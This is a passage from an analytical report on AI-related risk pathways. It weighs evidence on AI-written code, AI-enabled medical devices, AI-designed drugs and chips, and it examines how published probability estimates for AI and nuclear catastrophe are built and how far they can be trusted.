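The rewrite introduced 19 known errors, all since fixed. In one, Rust left a line of code out of the release version, although the version that developers use for testing worked normally. In another, the limit on the number of file names fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a number that only very large projects reached. Both errors appeared only under particular conditions and got past the reviewers and more than a million checks. The new version also fixes 128 old bugs, by Sumner's count. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has used the new Bun since 17 June. Willison (2026), a programmer, inspected his own copy and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

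This is good evidence that people can check some very large changes without reading every line. But a translation is unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Software written from scratch has no older program to compare it with, and often few tests. The reviewers were also copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may miss the same errors. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the best of six models secured 113 tasks, but 198 tasks were secured by at least one of the six, which suggests that a reviewer from another company would catch more errors.

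### Medical devices that contain AI

In 2021 the company Acclarent added AI to TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. A Reuters investigation, carried by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compares reports from before and after the change. In about three years without AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. In roughly four years with AI, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured. Two patients who had strokes are suing.

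That is about nine times as many reports a year, but it does not prove that AI made the device more dangerous. The investigation does not give the number of operations, and if surgeons used TruDi about nine times as often, the number of reports per operation did not change. Anyone who suspects a device may report it, several reports can describe one incident, and a report shows only that the device was present when something went wrong. Both lawsuits concern operations by the same surgeon, so they are not independent evidence about the device. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection.

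Recalls are better evidence, because a company has to accept that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices, or 6.3%. Recalls for diagnostic or measurement errors covered about 935,000 units. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices the FDA clears under the same rules.

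That comparison concerns only how early the recalls came, so it does not show a doubled recall rate. It may also exaggerate the difference, because many of the AI devices were new, and a device that has been on sale for two years cannot yet have been recalled in its fifth year.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used a slightly different list and found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 devices. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. This fits the idea that testing on patients catches flaws, but after adjustment for other differences the link was too uncertain to rely on. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of those that were software alone. This was the clearest pattern, so some of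 the recalls may have had little to do with AI. Problems with how people used the devices also stood out, and testing the software alone would miss those.

AI-enabled medical devices go through fairly light checks before sale. Most do not have to be tested on patients, because a company can cite an earlier device as similar, even if that device had no AI. Tuoi Tre News reports that about 15 of the 40 scientists in the FDA's main AI testing unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. None of this shows harm near the threshold of 50 deaths, but when a device misses a disease, the harm can go unreported because the patient seems to have died of the disease.

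### Drugs that AI designed

A drug has to pass much stricter tests. Laboratory and animal studies come first. Phase 1 trials then give the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. Phase 2 trials test whether it works in perhaps a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing drug in hundreds or thousands of patients, who are assigned to a treatment at random. About nine in ten drugs that enter trials never reach the market. AI can propose a thousand molecules in an afternoon, but each has to pass the same tests before it can be sold.

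The AI-designed drug closest to approval seems to be zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* says it was "designed with AI", though its developers also relied heavily on simulations of molecular physics. Takeda (2026), the Japanese company that owns the drug, reported two phase 3 trials in which about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12% on a placebo and 31% on the older drug apremilast. Zasocitinib is not yet on sale, but the FDA has accepted Takeda's application for priority review and aims to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

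In the same trials, 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib had a serious medical problem by week 16, compared with 1.5% on apremilast and under 1% on the placebo. These problems are not necessarily side effects, and Takeda reports no new safety concerns, but the trials let regulators examine the difference before millions of people take the drug.

Trials are much worse at detecting rare dangers. Takeda's application rests on nearly 3,000 patients. Even if all of them had taken zasocitinib, by the 3/n rule, seeing no cases of a side effect would rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. A drug that killed 1 patient in 5,000 could easily pass, and would kill 200 people if a million took it. Something like this happened without AI when Merck's painkiller Vioxx proved to increase the risk of heart attacks. Merck withdrew it in 2004, and David Graham of the FDA and colleagues later estimated that it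 had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

### Chips and machine parts

AI-designed hardware is already in use, though AI has usually done only part of the design. Google says it has used AlphaChip, an AI system that arranges the components in a chip's layout, for several generations of its own AI processors. Other researchers dispute whether it does this better than older software, but the dispute is not about safety. In 2006 NASA flew satellites with an antenna whose shape came from an evolutionary algorithm, a program that varies a design many times and keeps the best versions. NASA engineers have since used similar software to design metal brackets that hold scientific instruments. In 2024 the company LEAP 71 test-fired a rocket engine designed by its software, but that software applies rules written by engineers and does not learn from data.

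There seems to be no documented case of a flaw in an AI-designed chip, structure or engine part hurting anyone or causing a large failure. This is only modestly reassuring, because few such parts are used where a failure would kill people, and engineers test them as they would any other part.

A rare flaw in a chip can get into millions of computers, and a software update may not be able to fix it. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor, which was designed by people, turned out to give wrong answers in about one in nine billion random divisions. Intel offered replacements, at a cost of $475 million, and afterwards made much more use of formal proof to check its designs.

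### Whether checking can keep up

AI could let more flaws reach the public by increasing the amount of code that people have to check. Suppose programmers at a company make 1,000 changes a month, 1% of them contain a serious flaw, and reviewers catch 90% of the flaws. One flaw a month gets through. If AI raises the number of changes to 5,000 and both percentages stay the same, five get through. To get back to one, the reviewers would have to catch 98% of the flaws, with five times as many changes to read. They may catch a smaller share instead. *Securing AI-Generated Code* summarises a study which found that developers tend to skip critical review and to rate AI-generated code as more secure than human code.

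The reply is that machines can do much of the checking. Since the rewrite, an automatic tool has run Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, 100 billion times on varied inputs, leading to about 15 proposed fixes. Formal proof can go further because it covers every possible input. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers, which turn a programmer's text into instructions for the machine, and reported more than 325 bugs. They found no wrong output from the part of one compiler, CompCert, that its developers had proved correct, after the equivalent of six years of computing. Proofs used to take too much work for most software, but AI may greatly reduce that work.

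But a proof depends on its assumptions. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified systems and traced them largely to mistaken assumptions about the software and hardware around the verified code. A proof also can't correct a bad specification, such as the one for MCAS.

Checking can probably keep up with AI-written software when there is a precise specification of what the program must do, as when the old version of Bun served as the specification for the new one. It is more likely to fall behind on ordinary business software, which often has a vague specification and no outside inspector. For drugs, companies must by law run trials that computers can't shorten, such as a 16-week trial, so faster design mainly means more drugs waiting to be tested. The risk is that companies under pressure persuade regulators to accept simulations instead of trials on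 patients. Protection is weaker for medical devices that contain AI, because the law already allows many of them to be sold without a trial.

### The missing failure data

The useful measure is the share of AI-written changes that later cause a serious fault, compared with the share for human-written changes to similar systems. A list of failures can't settle the question, because the number of failures grows with the number of products. If output rises fivefold and the share of changes that cause serious faults drops to less than a fifth of its earlier level, checking is keeping up. If the share stays level, checking is falling behind, because there are five times as many serious faults even though each change is as safe as before.

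Large software companies could already measure whether AI-written changes cause more outages than human-written ones. If 2 in 1,000 human changes and 3 in 1,000 AI changes caused an outage, they would need about 39,000 changes of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would have to record which changes AI wrote, who or what reviewed them, and how much damage a failure could do, since engineers may give AI the easier work. They would also have to publish the results, including the kind of internal report that Amazon kept private.

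For medical devices, the most valuable missing data is how often doctors use each one. If the FDA had that, and every report included the software version, it could compare TruDi's injury rate before and after AI was added. AI-designed drugs will take longer to judge. A fair study would follow a large group of them for years after approval and compare how often they were withdrawn or given serious warnings with the rates for other drugs approved at the same time. So far there are too few AI-designed drugs to begin such a study.

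## How likely is each pathway, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Few of these pathways have a record of failures from which to calculate a probability, so researchers ask experts and practised forecasters for estimates, or model the steps in a pathway. The estimates use different thresholds for catastrophe, so each figure below is given with its own. A probability also needs a time period, and Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, refuses to write of "the probability of a nuclear war" without one. For example, a constant risk of 1% a year becomes a risk of about 63% over a century.

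### What the published figures count

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) ran the largest survey of nuclear specialists, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, which covered 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments). Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, calculated how often the United States or Russia might launch missiles because of a false alarm. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked professional forecasters whether neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI, would enter nuclear command systems. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a now-closed crowd-forecasting site, asked about cyberattacks.

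| Source | Event | Period | Method and date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years | by 2045 | survey, 2024 | experts 5%, superforecasters 1%, public 10% |
| Barrett and colleagues | American or Russian launch after a false alarm | one year | model, 2013 | median 0.9%, 90% range 0.02% to 7% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | by 2050 | survey, 2026 | experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
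| Saeri and colleagues | more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale | five years, to 2030 | Delphi panel, 2026 | at least 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute | existential catastrophe caused by AI | by 2100 | 22 people who disagreed | worried group 20%, sceptical group 0.12% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Russian cyberattack causes physical damage or casualties in a NATO country's energy or transport systems | October 2025 to April 2027 | crowd forecast, 2025 | 6% |
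| Wehsener and colleagues | neural networks in nuclear command, and public reports of it by 2038 | by 2028 | forecasters, 2022 | United States 20%, China 15% |

In this table, the superforecasters' 70% is for an event that might kill 50 people, while the 0.12% from the sceptical group, most of whom were superforecasters, is for the end of civilisation. The 6% for a Russian attack covers attacks with or without AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that Saeri and colleagues' panel assumed nobody would add new safeguards against AI risks. If safeguards improve, the risks could be lower than the panel estimated, even if it was right about the risks without new safeguards.

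Two of the figures remain hard to compare even when converted to the same period. A 5% chance between 2024 and 2045 is about 0.24% a year, roughly a quarter of Barrett and colleagues' median. But that median includes any mistaken launch, however few people it kills, and excludes deliberate attacks and every other nuclear state.

Secrecy affects the figures for AI in nuclear command. One of Wehsener and colleagues' forecasters gave the United States a 60% chance of using neural networks in nuclear command and a 35% chance that the public would find out if it did, so the chance of publicly known use was 21%. For China, the same forecaster gave 70% and 15%, or about 11%. The published figure was therefore lower for China, even though the forecaster thought China was more likely to use them.

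Even the people who run a survey can misdescribe its results. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had predicted that 23% of their panel would say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario best matched what had happened. The institute corrected its wording after criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

Several pathways have no published estimate of this kind. GovAI gives no probability for its scenario of a $100 billion grid attack, and Gartner predicts a national shutdown by 2028 without saying how likely it is. There also seems to be no published probability for a battle between automated forces, a mass crash of driverless cars or a deadly flaw in an AI-designed product.

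### How the nuclear estimates work

Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to an accident. They multiplied the probabilities of steps that must all happen, and added the rates of alternative causes. In simplified form, each kind of false alarm contributes:

mistaken launches a year = alarms a year × chance that an alarm reaches the leader × chance that the leader launches

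Adding the yearly launch rates from all kinds of alarm gives a total rate r, and the chance of at least one launch in a year is 1 − e^(−r). Because nobody knows the inputs precisely, the calculation was run 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. That uncertainty is why the upper end of the result is 350 times the lower end.

The last input is the weakest. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had made a leader consider an immediate nuclear response, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and Yeltsin did not launch. For events that have never happened, they started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the cases without a launch. With one such case, this gives an average launch probability of one in three. That number comes mainly from the starting assumption, since one case is very little evidence of what leaders do.

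Crises account for about half of the average risk in the model. Yet Barrett and colleagues put the average chance of a crisis at only 2.7% a year and its length at about three weeks, which gives an average of 14 hours of crisis a year. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median risk falls from 0.9% to 0.3%.

The model does not include AI, but its results suggest where AI would matter. Moving both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gives leaders longer to decide, also cuts the median from 0.9% to 0.3%. Software that gave officers as much extra time to check an alarm might therefore reduce the risk a great deal, but software that made leaders more ready to believe an alarm could cancel the benefit. A government would need its own records to estimate either effect. According to RAND, the United States does not appear to have a method it uses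 consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

The survey by Williams and colleagues comes closer to an estimate for AI. They asked experts and superforecasters about a policy under which the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain would jointly assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and suspend high-risk uses. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. The median absolute reduction in risk by 2045 was 0.5 percentage points (1 in 200) among experts and 0.04 percentage points (1 in 2,500) among superforecasters. These figures cover only the risk that the policy would remove, so the total risk from AI could be larger.

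The same survey gives little support to the fear that AI could cause a war by exposing hidden submarines. The median participant would not have changed their estimate if submarines became easier to detect. Many participants would have changed theirs, but they disagreed on whether it should go up or down.

### Why careful people differ

Suppose a nuclear catastrophe through AI needs five steps: an AI system reports an attack that isn't happening, other sensors fail to expose the mistake, officers pass the warning on, a leader launches, and the exchange spreads to cities. One person judges each step at 0.1, given that the earlier ones have happened. Another judges each at 0.5:

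0.1^5 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

0.5^5 ≈ 0.03, or about 3 in 100

The two answers differ by a factor of more than 3,000, though neither person thinks any step is impossible or certain. Even raising the probability of each step from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the result by 32, and the evidence is rarely good enough to choose between those values. In the aircraft identification experiments, for example, bad advice misled members of the public more than twice as often as West Point cadets. An analyst would have to decide which group better represents a tired officer in a warning centre.

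The estimates from the 22 people the Forecasting Research Institute brought together differed by a factor of about 170. A disagreement of less than threefold at each of five steps would be enough to produce a gap that large when the steps' probabilities are multiplied together.

Specialists in one field disagree almost as much. The middle half of Williams and colleagues' experts put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at between 1% and 18.5%. For a nuclear detonation by 2030 in mistaken retaliation, the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.1% to 10%, with a median of 1.3%. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study, treats such disagreement as a measure of how uncertain a forecast is. By that measure, the 1.3% median deserves little weight on its own.

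Some of the difference in estimates comes from how people interpret the same history. In the nuclear survey, people with low estimates stressed that no state had used a nuclear weapon since 1945 and that most leaders want to avoid disaster. People with high estimates pointed to wars involving nuclear powers, new military technology and the decline of arms control as reasons to think that the record since 1945 no longer applies. AI strengthens their argument only if it changes one of the steps that lead to nuclear use.

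### Long chains and long lists

Sceptics argue that a detailed scenario seems more probable than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations was. The invasion made the story easier to imagine, and the second group's estimate was about three times as high, although a suspension after an invasion cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason.

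A scenario in which an AI system mistakes a drone for a missile near Taiwan has the same appeal, but every added detail makes it less probable. That is a good reason to doubt this particular scenario, but a weaker reason to dismiss nuclear war, which could start in other ways.

People who worry more reply that many unlikely pathways add up. If ten independent pathways each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is:

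1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

The arithmetic is right, but the total depends heavily on the 1% estimate. People who are unsure about an unfamiliar event may write 1% when they have no better reason for it than for 0.01%. For 100 pathways, the total would be 63% at 1% each, but only 1% at 0.01% each. In the nuclear survey, the median expert gave an accidental detonation by 2030 a 1% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.05%.

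A shared cause changes both calculations in opposite directions. Suppose a serious international crisis occurs in one year in ten, and each of the five steps has a 50% chance in a crisis year and about a 5.6% chance in any other year. Each step still averages 10%, but the chance of the whole chain is about 1 in 320 a year instead of 1 in 100,000, because the steps tend to happen together.

Suppose that a crisis comes in 2% of years, that none of the ten pathways can happen without one, and that each has a 50% chance of happening when it comes. Each pathway still has a 1% chance a year, but the chance of at least one falls from 9.6% to about 2%. In a crisis year, however, five would happen on average. A flaw in one widely used AI model could have a similar effect. If the flaw has a 1% chance of appearing and would set off all ten failures, the chance of at least one failure is only 1%, but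 all ten would happen at once.

Assuming independence therefore underestimates the chance that every step in a long chain will happen, and overestimates the chance that at least one pathway on a long list will lead to disaster. The nuclear, weapons and grid pathways are probably linked in this way. Williams and colleagues' median expert put the chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and an invasion would roughly double that expert's estimate of the chance of nuclear catastrophe. A war over Taiwan would also make a clash between automated navies and an attack on a power grid more likely.

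Saeri and colleagues' results show how much the overall risk can depend on whether the individual risks are independent. Eighteen independent risks at 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but if all 18 came from a single cause, the chance could be as low as 10%.

The same problem affects models of attacks. Aguirre, Brass Gershovich and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, and for each they estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. If AI raised the first three by half, expected harm would be about 3.4 times as high. But if many of the extra attackers are beginners, the average success rate may fall, and multiplying separate estimates would then overstate the expected harm.

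### What near misses and incident databases can add

Near misses provide evidence about the early steps of a pathway. The yearly figures that Barrett and colleagues used add up to 999 first-stage alarms in the American missile warning system from 1977 to 1983. Six went on to a second stage, which usually means that another sensor seemed to confirm the first. None reached the third stage, at which the president decides whether to launch. With only six second-stage alarms, the 95% upper bound on the share that reach a president is 39%, so even a thousand first-stage alarms provide little evidence about the last steps.

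Near misses are hard to interpret because they also show that a safeguard worked. When Barrett and colleagues lowered the number of false alarms in their model, the estimated risk fell by less than they might have expected, because there were also fewer cases showing that officers could dismiss a false alarm.

These data are old because, when Barrett and colleagues wrote, the North American air defence command had released no false alarm rates since the mid-1980s. Outsiders cannot use these old figures to tell whether newer software has made warning more reliable.

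Databases of AI incidents are current and large, but they are less useful for calculating rates. MIT's AI Incident Tracker covers more than 1,400 incidents, according to MIT Sloan. Compilers of such databases depend largely on what companies disclose and what journalists find interesting, so they may record a strange chatbot answer but miss a failed military test that was kept secret.

Not all the entries describe harm, either. OECD's *AI Predicted to Drive Sophisticated Cybersecurity Threats by 2026* (2025), a page in an international incident monitor, lists a press forecast as an "AI hazard" and notes that it reports no actual event. The entry is clearly labelled, but anyone who counted every entry as a failure would be using predictions as evidence that those same predictions are right.

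Exposure is a bigger problem, as it was with the reports about the TruDi surgical system. If hospitals use a tool three times as much and people report twice the share of its errors, a database will show six times as many incidents even though the tool is no more dangerous. Few developers track use the way Waymo tracks miles driven. Without such records, a database can still show that a step in a pathway has happened, and sometimes that separate organisations have the same fault.

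### How earlier forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on global risks in 2022 with 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The participants underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

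This is a reason to suspect that the same kinds of people will expect highly capable agents to arrive later than they do. It does not show that they underestimate the risk of catastrophe, because better AI could also strengthen defences. Forecasters also do not underestimate every technology, since the participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

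The results don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the short-term questions, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's, which is a modest reason to use medians.

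Forecasts of rare events are much harder to check. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether such a disaster would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Users gave it a 1% chance, and it did not happen. A 5% forecast would have scored almost as well. Rejecting 5% as the true rate with 95% confidence would take 59 independent questions of this kind, all without a disaster.

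A much higher estimate can also be right even if the event doesn't happen. In a 2005 survey of 79 security specialists for the US senator Richard Lugar, the median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years was 20%. No attack came, but if the estimate was right, there was an 80% chance of that outcome. Barrett and colleagues, who used the survey to estimate the risk of nuclear terrorism, had already warned that its design probably pushed the answers up.

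Deadlines can also make forecasts misleading. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before 1 July 2026. Attackers hit more than 100 American water facilities that July, so those attacks would not count even if investigators concluded that AI played a part.

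The main nuclear forecast will be almost impossible to judge if there is no nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The superforecasters gave that outcome a 99% chance and the experts gave it 95%, so it would be only very weak evidence that the superforecasters' estimate was better. Forecasts about the steps that could lead to a catastrophe would be easier to check, because many of those events are common. For example, forecasters could predict how often officers in an exercise will accept a false warning from an AI system, or how many outages a large software company will trace to AI-written code. The results would be available within a year or two if armed forces and companies agreed to publish them.
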